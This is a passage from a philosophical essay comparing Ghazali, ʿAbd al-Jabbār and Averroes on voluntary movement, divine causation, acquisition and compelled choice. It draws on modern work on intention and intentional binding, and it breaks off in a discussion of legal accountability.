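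Ghazali had a reason for not identifying the difference with will. In *Moderation in Belief* he mentions a tremor that somebody wants to have. *Ghazali's Chapter on Divine Power in the Iqtiṣād* (2008), an annotated translation, takes him to mean that wanting and seeking a tremor will not produce one, and that only power would. Suppose a patient hopes that his doctor will see how badly his hand shakes, and it starts to shake as she comes in. He wanted the tremor but did not produce it. In the eighteenth problem of the *Incoherence*, Ghazali adds the opposite case of a man with a paralysed hand who wills to write but fails because he lacks power.

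It is less clear that people can notice their own power to act. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James describes a patient who had lost the feeling in his limbs. If someone held the patient's arm still while his eyes were closed and he tried to raise it, he was astonished, on opening his eyes, to find that it had not moved. To him, trying to raise his arm had felt just like raising it. The Ashʿarites held that a power exists only while its act does (the Muʿtazilites thought it exists beforehand), so they would have to say that the patient had no power to raise his arm at that moment, however sure he felt. People may therefore notice only that they are trying, which usually goes together with power but does not guarantee it.

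### Motives and aversions

ʿAbd al-Jabbār (c. 935–1025), the leading Muʿtazilite of his time and chief judge of the Iranian city of Rayy, said that a person's acts occur in line with his intentions and motives and do not occur when he is averse to them, provided he is in sound condition. This test does not depend on how a movement feels. A woman stands up when she has a reason to and stays in her chair when she would rather not stand. Her height is not her act, because it does not vary with her wishes.

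The test has to cover aversion as well as motive, because a patient might want his doctor to see his tremor. His hand shakes when he wants it to, but it also shakes when he is eating soup and badly wants it to be still. Other people can apply the test too, for example by offering him money to keep his hand still and seeing whether he does.

The Ashʿarites did not think this pattern shows that people produce their acts, because God might create the motive and the movement side by side, as with fire and the burning of cotton. But this objection concerns where the movement comes from, so someone who believes that God creates both can still use ʿAbd al-Jabbār's test to tell which movements are voluntary.

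Sleepers are harder to classify. A man who turns over in his sleep has no motive he could report, yet ʿAbd al-Jabbār counted what a sleeper does as his own act. His school therefore added that an act may match a person's motives either in fact or by supposition. The sleeper's act matches by supposition, because he would have turned over if he had had a motive to do so.

This counts too many movements as voluntary. Most people can blink when they have a reason to, but a man does not blink voluntarily when a fly hits his eye. To exclude that blink, one has to ask whether he would still have blinked if he had been averse to it. The same question has no clear answer for the sleeper, because he can hardly be averse to turning over unless he is at least half awake. The Ashʿarite contrast does not settle the sleeper's case either, since a man who is fast asleep notices nothing about his movements.

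ʿAbd al-Jabbār's test works better for absent-minded movements. Suppose a man at a concert drums his fingers on his seat without realising it. Because he is unaware of the drumming, he notices no difference between it and a tremor. But he stops as soon as his neighbour glares at him, which a man with palsy cannot do, so the drumming responds to his motives. On a strict reading of Ghazali's definition, which requires an agent to know what he wills, the drumming would not be an act.

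Mistakes are harder to classify. A woman who absent-mindedly puts salt in her coffee does something she is averse to, so by ʿAbd al-Jabbār's test it seems not to be her act. But she was not twitching, since her motive was to sweeten the coffee and her hand moved accordingly. Whether her movement matches her motives depends on whether one describes it as adding a spoonful from the jar or as adding salt.

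Some movements pass the test for being voluntary only up to a point. A diver can hold her breath for a minute or two because she wants to, but not for an hour. It seems better to say that breathing is partly under her control than to classify each breath as simply voluntary or involuntary.

### The dead man's hand

Nobody feels another person's power or knowledge, so we have to infer them from what the person does. Theologians generally trusted this inference. The Muʿtazilites taught that a deed shows that its doer has power, and that a well-ordered deed shows that he has knowledge. Ghazali writes in *Moderation in Belief* that it would be foolish to watch a writer produce neat lines and doubt that he knows how to write.

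In the seventeenth problem of the *Incoherence*, an opponent argues that Ghazali's own principles leave no difference between voluntary movement and shivering. Ghazali holds that neither of two distinct things implies the other, and that God can do whatever is not impossible. The opponent infers that God could create a will without knowledge of what it wills, or knowledge without life. God could also make a dead man sit up and write whole volumes, with his eyes open and fixed on his work, although the man sees nothing and has neither life nor power. In that case, the opponent says, orderly work would no longer show that the person who does it has knowledge or power.

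Ghazali rejects some of these possibilities. He says it is impossible to affirm and deny the same thing, to affirm something particular while denying the general thing it includes, or to affirm two things while denying one of them. A will without knowledge would therefore be a contradiction. So would knowledge in a stone, because a stone is inorganic, and people use "inorganic" to mean something without cognition.

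But in the story the dead man knows and wills nothing, and only his body moves. Ghazali therefore accepts that God could make him write, and says people reject the story only because it goes against the usual course of events.

Ghazali holds that if God moved a dead man's hand to write a book, the order in the book would still show knowledge, but the knowledge would be God's, since God is the agent who arranges the movements. This keeps the principle that order comes from someone who knows, but readers can no longer infer, as they usually do, that the person holding the pen has that knowledge. The same problem arises with living writers. Ghazali thinks that God creates the movements of their hands as well, so the order in their books should also be evidence only of God's knowledge.

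Ghazali's answer about shivering partly fills this gap. He says that people know the difference between shivering and voluntary movement from their own case. When they see someone else make many coherent movements, they come to know that that person has power over the movements. In his view, God creates this knowledge in them through the regular course of events. They know that the movements came from power on this occasion, but this does not prove that the movements could never have come about otherwise.

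On this account, God gives an observer the right belief about a writer's power in ordinary circumstances, and the observer does not deduce it from the writing. Ghazali had used the same idea to answer a man who worries that the book he left at home may have turned into a horse. He replied that God has created in us the knowledge that he will not do such things, and stops creating it when he performs a miracle. So people who watched the dead man write would not know that he had power over his hand, but they might well believe it. Ghazali does not explain how they could tell this belief from knowledge.

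Averroes objects that knowledge must match the nature of the thing known. If God could always do either of two opposites and followed no fixed standard, he would be like a tyrannical prince whose acts nobody can predict. Nobody would have lasting knowledge of anything, "even for the twinkling of an eye". Averroes concludes that if people do know what to expect, something in the things themselves must make their expectations true. The theologians call this habit, and the philosophers call it nature.

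People can therefore know that the writer understands his book only if understanding and writing have a stable connection. Ghazali, who did not think that God acts at random, can agree and say that God's decree makes the connection stable. Averroes has a better objection to the claim that God creates the knowledge in us, because that claim alone does not explain why it is knowledge rather than a lucky guess.

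Averroes's specific comment on the dead man is brief and rather indirect. He says the philosophers regard the hand as the organ of the intellect, with which people write and practise other arts. If something inorganic could have intelligence, he argues, an intellect might exist without doing its work, like warmth that never warmed anything. This is an argument against a thinking stone, or an intellect without a hand, but the opponent's example was a hand without an intellect.

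Averroes could have used Aristotle's view that a dead man's hand is a hand in name only, because it can no longer do what hands do. He might then say that the dead man does not write at all, and that God is using a piece of flesh as a pen. But Ghazali could accept that description, since he also says that God performs the action. To go further, Averroes would have to prove that God cannot use flesh in this way, which he does not try to do here. On a related question, whether a human soul could come to exist in earth without first passing through plants, blood and sperm, Averroes says that both sides call their views self-evident and neither has a proof, and he tells readers to consult their own hearts.

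### Bees and spiders

In *Moderation in Belief*, Ghazali uses orderly work for another purpose, to argue against the Muʿtazilite view that living creatures produce their own movements. He argues that nobody can create what he does not know, and that people do not know how many movements they make or exactly what those movements are. A newborn baby moves towards the breast and sucks, and a kitten finds its mother while its eyes are still closed. A spider that has never learned geometry makes a web whose regular shape would astonish a geometer.

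His most detailed example is the honeycomb. A circle encloses more space than any other shape with the same perimeter, but circles leave gaps when packed together. Squares fit together without gaps, but their corners are far from their centres, so they hold less and suit the bee's rounded body badly. Ghazali says that hexagons also leave no gaps, and that among the shapes with few sides that fit together this way, they come closest to the circle in the space they enclose.

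He is right about the geometry. With the same length of wall, a regular hexagon encloses about 91 per cent of the area of a circle, a square about 79 per cent, and an equilateral triangle about 60 per cent. These three are the only regular polygons that cover a surface without gaps when used alone. The corners that meet at a point must add up to 360 degrees, as three hexagon corners of 120 degrees do. If a regular polygon has more than six sides, three of its corners add up to more than 360 degrees and two add up to less.

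Ghazali doubts that bees know all this, since most people do not. He concludes that God, who does know it, creates the movements by which they build. According to *Ghazali's Chapter on Divine Power in the Iqtiṣād*, he thinks that God also creates a power in the animal, but that this power accompanies the movement without producing it. The bee is therefore much like the dead man, except that it is alive and has a power that accompanies its movements.

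*The Wisdom in God's Creation*, another book under Ghazali's name, has a similar passage about the spider. In the translation in *On the Spider* (2011), she hides while her fine threads entangle the legs of flies, hurries out to seize one, and leaves it hobbled until she is hungry again. In this way she achieves "what humans attain through discursive thought and artifice". The passage attributes this to God, who directs her.

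Averroes can explain how a spider builds its web without saying that it knows geometry or that God moves its legs. Aristotle had pointed out in the *Physics* that spiders and ants make things without art, inquiry or deliberation, and he took this as evidence that nature works towards ends. In his comments on the eighteenth problem, Averroes mentions animals that possess "many arts by nature". He says that their representations do not come from the senses and seem to lie between what the senses perceive and what the intellect understands. A bee could then build well because of something in the bee, without knowing geometry, though Averroes would still trace its nature back to God.

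If a nature can produce orderly work without knowledge, neat writing does not by itself prove that the writer knows anything. This weakens the argument from orderly work more than Ghazali would like. Averroes can still say that order ultimately comes from God's knowledge, but an observer needs further evidence to tell whether a particular creature understands what it is doing.

One way to get evidence of whether a movement is voluntary is to interfere with it. In the 1870s, the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre described a digger wasp that drags a paralysed cricket to the mouth of her burrow, leaves it there while she inspects the inside, and then pulls it in. When Fabre moved the cricket a short distance away during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. He did this about forty times, and each time she repeated what had looked like a sensible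 precaution instead of taking the cricket straight in. Wasps from another colony, however, gave up the extra inspection after two or three attempts.

Both wasps worked in an equally orderly way until Fabre interfered, and only then did they differ in how flexibly they pursued what they were doing. ʿAbd al-Jabbār also tests for variation, but he tests whether a person's actions vary with his motives, which observers can often discover by asking him. Observers can't ask wasps about their motives, and even the more adaptable wasps may have learned to skip a step without understanding why it was useless.

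### The felt time of a movement

In *Voluntary Action and Conscious Awareness* (2002), Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras looked for a measurable sign of the difference people notice between their own voluntary and involuntary movements. Participants watched a clock whose hand went round once every 2.56 seconds. In one condition, they pressed a key whenever they chose. In another, a magnetic pulse to the part of the brain that controls movement made a finger twitch. In a third, the magnetic device clicked without causing any movement. In each case, a tone followed a quarter of a second later, and participants reported where the clock hand had been when they moved, heard the click or heard the tone.

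They also judged the timing of each event when it occurred alone. The difference between the two sets of reports showed how far the sequence had shifted the felt time of each event.

| Event before the tone | Shift in felt time of this event | Shift in felt time of the tone | Effect on the felt interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | 15 ms later | 46 ms earlier | 61 ms shorter |
| Twitch caused by a magnetic pulse | 27 ms earlier | 31 ms later | 58 ms longer |
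| Click without a movement | 7 ms earlier | 8 ms earlier | 1 ms shorter |

Participants thus perceived a voluntary movement and its effect as closer together in time than they were, and an induced movement and the tone after it as further apart. Psychologists call the shortening of the perceived interval "intentional binding". Many have used it to measure people's sense of agency, because participants report only times and are unlikely to guess which answers would make them look like agents.

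Results varied considerably around the averages, so the method could not tell whether a particular movement was voluntary. The conditions also differ in more than will. The pulse takes a person by surprise and comes with a click and a tap on the scalp, whereas she chooses when to press a key. She may also think that her key press causes the tone but that the twitch only accompanies it. If so, the experiment may have measured how people perceive causes.

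Marc Buehner tested this in *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* (2012) by having a machine press the button in some trials. People also judged the interval between the machine's press and its effect to be shorter than it was. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019), Suzuki, Lush, Seth and colleagues had participants in virtual reality either press a button while seeing a virtual hand make the same movement, or keep still and watch the virtual hand press it. The timing and appearance of the events were matched, and the binding was equally strong in both cases.

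These results make it hard to treat a shortened interval as a sign of will, because seeing one event as the cause of another seems to be enough to shorten the interval. Intention may still add something in other circumstances, but a researcher would have to show more shortening than the perception of a cause explains. Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras did find a large difference between pressing a key and undergoing a twitch, but it may not be a difference in how it feels to will something.

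### Knowing without looking

The participants in these experiments knew without the clock whether they had pressed the key. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe argued that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing it. A man who writes on a blackboard with his eyes shut knows what he is writing, though he has to open them to see whether the words are legible.

This kind of knowledge is not enough to make a movement intentional. A patient can tell without looking that her leg kicked when a doctor tapped her knee. Anscombe therefore adds that an action is intentional if one can ask the agent "Why?" in a sense that calls for a reason. A person can reject the question by saying that the movement was involuntary, as the patient would, or that he was not aware of what he was doing. The man who drums his fingers at the concert could truthfully say he was not aware of it,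 so on Anscombe's account he is not drumming intentionally. He still passes ʿAbd al-Jabbār's test, which means that a movement can be responsive to motives without being intentional.

Her account also gives the Muʿtazilites an answer to Ghazali's argument about ignorance. The man at the blackboard doesn't know which muscles he is using or how many times his wrist turns, but he knows what he is doing under the description "writing my name", and that may be all the knowledge an agent needs.

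Anscombe explains what is special about this knowledge with the example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's record does not match what is in the basket, the record is wrong, but if the shopping list does not match, the man has made a mistake in his shopping. She borrows Aquinas's description of practical knowledge as "the cause of what it understands". Averroes had said much the same, but only about God's knowledge.

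Donald Davidson objected with the example of a man who presses hard on a sheet of paper, hoping to make ten carbon copies, but does not know whether the tenth is coming out. If it is, he is making ten copies intentionally, so it seems that people can do something intentionally without knowing they are doing it. James's patient, who wrongly thought he was lifting his arm, raises a related difficulty. Anscombe can reply that the patient made a mistake in performance, like the shopper who picks up the wrong tin. But Davidson's example suggests that, without looking, people often reliably know only something more modest, such as that they are pressing hard or trying to make copies.

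This modest knowledge is enough to distinguish the man at the blackboard from the dead man in the *Incoherence*. The living man can say what he is writing and why, even with his eyes shut, while the dead man does not know that he is writing anything, even though his eyes are open and fixed on the page.

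## Human choice when the will itself is caused

Ghazali says that only a being with a will can act, yet his own school taught that human power has no effect on anything. Averroes used this against him by suggesting that an opponent might call "natural act" the literal phrase and "voluntary act" the metaphor. If the agents we can observe have no effect, he asks, how can anyone know that the real agent, God, acts through knowledge and will? The theologians took their idea of a willing agent from human beings and applied it to a God who produces everything, which is strange if human beings produce nothing.

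Averroes's reversal does not quite work against an Ashʿarite, who holds that neither a person nor a fire has any effect. For him, fire cannot replace the person as the standard example of an agent. Still, Averroes leaves Ghazali with an awkward choice. If an agent must have an effect, God is the only agent, and the man who threw his victim into the fire was not one. If an agent need not have an effect, someone can be the agent of an event he does not produce. Ghazali's examples of human agents help him only if this is possible, and the Ashʿarites had a theory of how it could be.

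### Acquisition

The theory of acquisition takes its name from the Qur'an, which speaks of what each soul has acquired. According to the Ashʿarites, when a man signs a letter, God creates the movement of his hand and, at the same moment, a power in him over that particular movement. The power is directed at the movement but does not cause it, because God does. The man thereby "acquires" the movement, so it counts as his when God or other people judge him. If his hand had merely trembled, God would have created the movement without the power.

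Ghossein (2021), in *Reason and Revelation in Islamic Political Theology*, finds the same theory in two Ashʿarites who wrote before Ghazali, al-Baqillani (d. 1013) and al-Baghdadi (d. 1037). Baqillani calls God the creator of the act and the human being its acquirer. Baghdadi says that God makes a person's movement and that the person is the mover. He presents this as a middle course between the Jahmiyya, who compared voluntary movements to the pulsing of veins, and the Qadariyya, who thought that people make their own acts and that God has no part in them.

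Baghdadi's word for "mover" means something in motion, which also describes a stone rolling down a hill. The man must therefore differ from the stone in the power that God creates in him, but it is hard to say what that power contributes. Frank (1994), in *Al-Ghazālī and the Ashʿarite School*, cites Ghazali's teacher Juwayni for the view that the power has no influence on the act and relates to it as knowledge relates to what is known. For example, a woman's knowledge that it is raining is about the rain but does not cause it.

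The comparison shows that something in a person can be directed at an event without affecting it. But nobody expects knowledge of the rain to affect the rain, whereas a power seems to be meant to affect things. Juwayni apparently came to agree. Rayan (2018), in *Causality and its Ethical Status in al-Ghazali's Epistemological System*, quotes a report that Juwayni considered a power with no effect to be no power at all. Juwayni concluded that a person's act depends on his power, that the power depends on a further cause, and that the series of causes ends in God. On this view people have a real effect on the world, which means abandoning the doctrine that only God does.

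### One act under two powers

Ghazali's most detailed discussion of human power is in *Moderation in Belief*. He wants to avoid both the view that people have no power over their movements and the Muʿtazilite view that people create their own movements. The obvious objection is that the same movement cannot be in both God's power and a person's, since one power would cancel the other. Ghazali replies that this would be true only if both powers were related to the movement in the same way. In his view, God's power originates the movement and the person's does not, so neither cancels the other.

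Ghazali reserves the word "creator" for one who brings something into existence by his own power. When a man moves his hand, both his power and the movement exist through God's power, so Ghazali calls him the one who acquires the movement rather than its creator.

The Muʿtazilites asked how a power could be related to a movement without producing it. Ghazali answers that knowledge and will are also related to their objects without producing them. He adds that the Muʿtazilites accept such a power themselves, because they hold that a sitting man already has the power to stand, even though it has not yet produced that movement.

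Frank calls this argument specious, and he seems right. The sitting man's power produces nothing yet but will when he uses it, whereas Ghazali has to explain a power that produces nothing even while someone is using it.

Frank doubts that Ghazali believed in such a power. In the same chapter, Ghazali defines power as that through which its object becomes actual, provided there is a will and something ready to receive the effect, which sounds like a power that has an effect. He never clearly repeats Juwayni's statement that human power has no influence, and he ends by saying that he has covered as much as a short handbook needs.

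Later in the book, Ghazali mentions the question of whether human power extends to opposites, and treats it as one believers need not settle. But he needs an answer himself, because in the *Incoherence* he denies that the sun is an agent on the ground that it cannot withhold its light. If he agreed with other Ashʿarites that a power exists only together with its act, then a man signing a letter has no power at that moment to leave it unsigned, and fails the test for the same reason as the sun.

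In *The Revival of the Religious Sciences*, written after he left Baghdad, Ghazali illustrates the two powers with an execution. People call both the prince who orders it and the executioner killers. The killing depends on the power of both men, but in different respects. Similarly, Ghazali says, God is an agent because he originates things, and a human being is an agent because he is the place in which God creates power, after creating knowledge and will there.

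The example makes the theory look easier than it is. The prince gives an order and the executioner swings a sword, so each man does something that the other does not. In Ghazali's theory, God creates the order, the executioner's obedience and the movement of the sword. The executioner is only the place where some of this happens. We don't say that a hospital performed an operation because a surgeon operated there. Ghazali could reply that hospitals, unlike people, have no knowledge or will. That difference is real, but he has now given "agent" a second, weaker meaning for human beings after refusing to let the philosophers do the same for God.

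### Three kinds of movement

Book 35 of the *Revival*, on God's unity and trust in God, describes three kinds of human movement. Rayan summarises them as follows.

- **Natural:** a man who tries to stand on water sinks as it parts beneath him, whatever he wants.
- **Voluntary:** he breathes because he wills to, but he cannot live without breathing and so is compelled to will it.
- **Chosen:** he writes, which he can do or not do depending on his will.

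In the *Incoherence*, Ghazali had called "natural act" a contradiction but allowed a loose sense of the phrase, which is presumably the sense he uses here. Rayan says Ghazali takes the classification from the theologians.

Ghazali also describes a man who blinks when someone brings a needle close to his eye. Rayan groups this blink with writing, because the man realises that it is good to close his eye. In other ways it is more like breathing, since he does not deliberate and probably could not keep his eye open if he tried.

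The blink helps explain why Ghazali thinks even writing is compelled. The man sees the needle, judges that closing his eye would be good, wills to close it, and closes it. When he writes a letter, he goes through the same steps more slowly, and he may hesitate for an hour because it is not obvious to him whether writing would be good. Once he judges that it would, Ghazali thinks, his will follows as surely as it did with the needle. The Arabic word for choice, *ikhtiyār*, is related to *khayr*, "good", and Ghazali understands choosing as willing what seems best.

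### From knowledge to movement

In *Ghazālī's Influence on Mullā Ṣadrā's View of Causal Necessity and Freewill*, Meisami (2024) quotes Ghazali's description of how a limb comes to move. The movement follows the power to act, the power follows the will's motive, and the motive follows a judgement of the intellect or the senses. Ghazali says all of this happens in a person by necessity and without his knowing it.

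Ghazali supports this with a regress argument. People do not decide what to will by first willing to will it. If they did, they would need another act of will before that one, and so on forever. He concludes that willing is not up to us, although we do the willing.

The regress shows that some acts of will do not result from earlier ones, but not that something else determines them. Scotus, who thought that a person can decline to will what she judges best, could say that she settles what she wills in the act of willing it, not beforehand. Ghazali excludes this possibility only by assuming that the will always follows a judgement, which the regress does not prove.

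Experience also seems to count against the theory. A student can judge that he ought to get up and still stay in bed. Ghazali, who allows that the senses can make judgements, might answer that the student's senses have judged staying in bed to be better. This answer saves the theory but makes it difficult to imagine a case that would refute it.

Ghazali calls the judgement a condition of the will. As Rayan explains, Ghazali does not say that the judgement produces the will, because he thinks this would give the will a source other than God's power. In his view, God does not create life without a body to receive it, knowledge without life, or will without knowledge. A body is therefore a condition of life, but it does not produce life.

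This explains why nobody has a will without knowledge. It does not explain why a will must appear as soon as the intellect has made its judgement, since many bodies never come to life. Ghazali explains that by the order God has laid down, in which whatever comes earlier or later does so by necessity. The historian Frank Griffel, whom Meisami cites on this passage, finds the word "necessity" problematic because it suggests that God had no alternative to this order. Ghazali had objected to the philosophers' God for the same reason.

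### Compelled to choose

Ghazali concludes that a human being is compelled to choose. He uses "compelled" to mean that what happens in a person comes from something other than that person, and "chooses" to mean that a will arises in the person once the intellect has judged an act to be good. He places people between fire and God. Fire is purely compelled, because it burns without judging or willing anything. God purely chooses, and does so without deliberating, since Ghazali thinks it absurd that God could be undecided.

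Someone can be compelled to choose without contradiction if Ghazali's explanations of "compelled" and "choose" are right, because the first concerns where the choice comes from and the second what it consists of. A woman who chooses a book because a friend recommended it has still chosen it. Ghazali extends this to every influence on her choice, including those that made her the sort of person who trusts that friend.

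Ghazali's account of human choice in the *Revival* does not fit his definition of an agent in the *Incoherence*. He calls a human being only the "place" and "channel" of judgement, will and movement. He asks whether these come from the person and answers, "No and once again no!" On this account, people meet every requirement of his definition except that their acts must proceed from them.

Avicenna could also reasonably ask Ghazali why the philosophers' God does not choose, if a person chooses even when he could not have willed anything else. That God knows and approves of what he does, and nothing outside him compels him. Ghazali could reply that the human kind of choice is too imperfect to attribute to God. But then he can no longer use human beings as examples of agents in the full sense, and his argument about the man and the fire depends on treating the man as one.

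The *Revival* also undermines that argument with an example. *Providence and Predestination in Al-Ghazali* (Levering, 2010) retells it: a king reprieves a condemned man with a stroke of his pen, and the man foolishly thanks the pen. Ghazali thinks that thanking the king would also be a mistake, since God moves the king. He compares people who credit the king to ants on a sheet of paper that see the tip of the pen and imagine nothing beyond it. In the *Incoherence*, he had identified the agent as the man who used the fire, rather than the fire itself. His reasoning in the *Revival* would have required him to look past the man as well.

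The later Iranian philosopher Mullā Ṣadrā (d. c. 1636) read the *Revival* closely, and Meisami argues that Ghazali's "compelled chooser" shaped his account of freedom. Mullā Ṣadrā also drew on the theologian Fakhr al-Din al-Razi (d. 1210), who had spoken of being compelled in one's choice. Mullā Ṣadrā wanted to explain a saying of the Shiʿite tradition that human action is neither compulsion nor complete independence but something in between. He took this to mean that a person is free in exactly the respect in which he is compelled, not that people are partly free and partly compelled. He could say this because he thought that only God exists independently and that a human will is a lower degree of God's own will. But he also accepted Avicenna's principle that causes make their effects necessary, and called the Ashʿarite denial of it "a disgusting doctrine". He therefore kept Ghazali's phrase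 but rejected the view of causes that had made Ghazali's version so difficult.

### Averroes on decree and will

Averroes gives an account of human action in *Exposition of the Methods of Proof*, a work on what the Qur'an teaches and how theologians have argued about it. He begins with an apparent conflict between verses suggesting that God determines everything people do and verses holding people responsible for their actions. He thinks both are right. God has given us powers to do either of two opposites, but we can use them only if outside circumstances are favorable and nothing prevents us.

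Outside circumstances also affect what we want. *Free Will in Averroes' Compatibilism* (Long, Mahmood and Ismail, 2025) quotes a passage in which Averroes describes the will as an urge that arises when we imagine something or judge it to be true. He says this judgement "happens to us from events outside ourselves" and is not our choice. We want a desirable thing without choosing to and move towards it, and we run away from a frightening one. He finds this idea in a Qur'anic verse about angels who go before and behind each person and watch over him.

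The will also depends on causes that God has put in our bodies, and these limit what we can want and do. Averroes thinks that the inner and outer causes follow a fixed order, and that this order is what the Qur'an means by God's decree. Since our acts result from these causes, they too happen in a fixed order, at particular times and in a particular measure.

Averroes's account is surprisingly close to Ghazali's. Both think that the will follows a judgement we do not choose, and that the whole process happens as God has arranged it. The main difference is that Averroes thinks the causes in God's order really produce their effects.

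Even this difference is less firm than Averroes's reply to Ghazali suggests. Muslims commonly said that there is no agent but God. In a note, Levering quotes a study by Ismail Mohamed, which says Averroes offers two ways of understanding this. One is that other causes are agents only by metaphor, because they depend on God for their existence. The other distinguishes agents from creators. An ordinary agent changes one quality into another, as fire makes cold water hot, but only God creates. The second agrees with what Averroes says about fire against Ghazali. The first would concede much of what Ghazali wanted, since it would make both the fire and the man who used it agents only by metaphor.

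### A merchant's decision

Suppose a merchant in Tunis has to take cloth to Alexandria. He can go by sea, which is quicker, or overland with a caravan that leaves on Thursday. On Tuesday he hears that pirates have taken two ships. He thinks about it overnight, decides the caravan would be better, and pays for a place in it the next morning.

In Ghazali's terms, this is a chosen act, because the merchant hesitated before he judged one route to be better, and his will followed that judgement. God created the merchant's knowledge of the pirates, then the judgement, the will to go by land, the power to hand over the money, and the movement of his hand. Each step prepared him for the next without producing it. The merchant did choose, but he was compelled to choose as he did.

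Averroes would begin with the news of the pirates, an outer cause that made the merchant afraid to sail, though he did not choose to be afraid. The caravan was another outer cause, because without it he could not have gone by land, however much he wanted to. His health and his timidity were inner causes. If he had been too ill to ride, he could not have joined the caravan, and if he had been less timid, the news might not have changed his plans. His hand moved because he wanted to pay and had the strength to do it. The way the pirates, the caravan, his health and his timidity combined was part of God's decree.

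Suppose a second merchant hears the same news and sails anyway. Ghazali and Averroes both have to explain his decision by some difference between the two men or their situations. Rayan notes that Ghazali traces different choices to differences in people's minds. Averroes could mention the second merchant's courage, or a debt due next month. Neither would say that the two men could have been exactly alike up to the moment of decision and still have decided differently.

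Averroes and Ghazali can both say that the merchant would probably have sailed if he had not heard the news, but they explain this differently. According to Averroes, the news frightened him. Ghazali holds that God created the fear, which He does not normally do without the news. The news is part of the order in which God does things and has no influence of its own.

Ghazali's account cannot easily explain the choice of a merchant to whom the two routes seem equally good. Like the hungry man with the two dates, he has no judgement for his will to follow. Ghazali must either say that some judgement always favours one option, as the philosophers did, or admit that the will sometimes moves without one.

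### Whether Ghazali leaves people any agency

Historians disagree about how much agency Ghazali leaves to people such as the merchant. Thérèse-Anne Druart compared the *Incoherence* with *Moderation in Belief* in a paper subtitled "Are People Really Agents?" The answer depends partly on which of Ghazali's books one trusts most and partly on whether he believed in causes other than God.

Michael Marmura reads Ghazali as a fairly orthodox Ashʿarite who repeatedly affirms that God's power directly creates every human act, including every human choice. On this reading, the merchant's judgement, will and power never produce anything. Marmura thinks Ghazali writes in the *Revival* as if one thing led to another because the book is a practical guide for people seeking God, not a treatise on causes.

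Frank holds that Ghazali privately abandoned the Ashʿarite position. He thinks Ghazali believed in a closed system of created causes, in which certain perceptions and thoughts determine the will, the will activates the power, and the power necessarily produces the act. On this reading, God created the system but does not intervene in it, and could not have willed a different one. The merchant's power would then really move his hand, although he could not have used it differently.

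Much of Frank's evidence consists of things that Ghazali does not say. For example, Ghazali insists in *Moderation in Belief* that God creates the displacement of the water when a hand moves through it, and Frank points out that he never says whether God uses the hand to do it. Such omissions are suggestive in a writer as careful as Ghazali. But he also broke off other discussions in the same handbook because they were too long for it, so his silence does not necessarily mean that he held a hidden view. Frank's interpretation better fits the definition of power as that "through which" something becomes actual, while Marmura's better fits the passages in which Ghazali says plainly that God alone is the agent.

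Griffel calls the human being in Ghazali's account a "free agent", but in a limited sense. A person is the place where a choice occurs, and he necessarily chooses whatever seems to benefit him most. Someone could accept this description and still say the person has no agency, since Ghazali himself uses the word "place" to deny that the act comes from the person.

Ghossein goes further, arguing that God gives people a power and leaves them relatively free to use it. He notes that Ghazali attacks those who excuse wrongdoers by attributing everything to God, and that the Qur'an's commands would be pointless if people had no power to obey. He criticises the historian Maria De Cillis for basing a strongly predestinarian interpretation on the *Revival* when *Moderation in Belief* gives a fuller theory.

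Ghossein is right that Ghazali wanted to keep some human power. But in *Moderation in Belief*, Ghazali says that God creates both the power and the movement, which leaves the person nothing to do with the power by himself. Commands do not require independence either, since a command could be one of the causes that lead someone to obey, as the news about the pirates led the merchant to go by land. Ghossein's claim that God does not predetermine human actions therefore goes beyond the evidence, and it is hard to reconcile with the *Revival*, where a person's judgement and will both arise by necessity.

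### Whether they were compatibilists

Legenhausen called Avicenna a compatibilist, and the word seems to fit Ghazali too, because he says that people are compelled and yet choose, and he treats them as accountable. But compatibilists usually explain a free act as one produced by a person's own desires and judgements. On their account, a woman leaves a room freely if she leaves because she wants to, but not if someone drags her out. On Marmura's interpretation, Ghazali cannot explain the difference this way, because her wish to leave produces nothing. He can say only that the wish accompanies her movement when she walks out and not when she is dragged. On Frank's interpretation, Ghazali is much closer to an ordinary compatibilist.

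The word "compatibilist" suits Averroes better, because he thinks that people's desires really move them. Long and colleagues call him a compatibilist for this reason, but they also say that human intellect and will make nature partly contingent, so that more than one outcome is possible. These claims are hard to reconcile. If the merchant could have gone by sea with all the causes exactly the same, then the causes did not determine his choice, and his freedom is not an example of freedom under determinism.

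Long and colleagues also compare God's knowledge of human acts to an astronomer's knowledge of an eclipse. Predicting an eclipse does not cause it. But astronomers can predict eclipses because the heavens move in a fixed order, so the comparison hardly suggests that people could do otherwise. It also conflicts with Averroes's reply to Ghazali, where he says that God's knowledge produces the things God knows.

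David Burrell, who translated book 35 of the *Revival*, thinks the usual choice between compatibilism and libertarianism is inadequate, especially when the question concerns a creator and his creatures, as Levering reports. (Libertarians hold that people are free and that earlier causes do not determine their free acts.) On this view, God *creates* an act and a person *performs* it, and these are different relations to the same act. God's contribution therefore need not reduce the person's, in the way that one man's lifting reduces another's when they carry a table together.

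This is a reasonable defence of Ghazali's claim that one act can fall under two powers. But the difficulty about choice remains, because Ghazali and Averroes both also describe a necessary order among created things. The merchant's judgement comes from what he has heard and what he is like, and his will follows his judgement. Even without mentioning God, one could ask whether a man who decides this way is free. Averroes holds that people have the power to do either of two opposites, but he also thinks that circumstances determine which they want. He does not explain in what sense the other remains possible for them.

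## Responsibility, duress and other excuses

If the merchant refuses to pay the caravan leader, or kills him in a quarrel, a court has to decide whether to hold him responsible, even if philosophers still disagree about whether he could have gone by sea. Ghazali and Averroes both dealt with such questions as jurists. Ghazali discussed who is answerable to the law, and for what, in *al-Mustaṣfā*, his last major work on legal theory. Averroes served as a judge in Seville and Córdoba and compared the rulings of the Muslim legal schools in *Bidāyat al-mujtahid* ("The Distinguished Jurist's Primer").

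### Who can receive a command

Muslim jurists use *taklīf*, or accountability, to mean being subject to God's commands and prohibitions. *The Epistemology and Ethics of Taklif* (Alaghbri 2020) explains that the Ashʿarites thought of it as a kind of speech, which is pointless unless the hearer can understand it. Ghazali says that obedience requires an intention to comply, and that nobody can intend to do something without knowing what it is and understanding the command to do it. Stones and horses therefore have no duties, because they can't understand commands.

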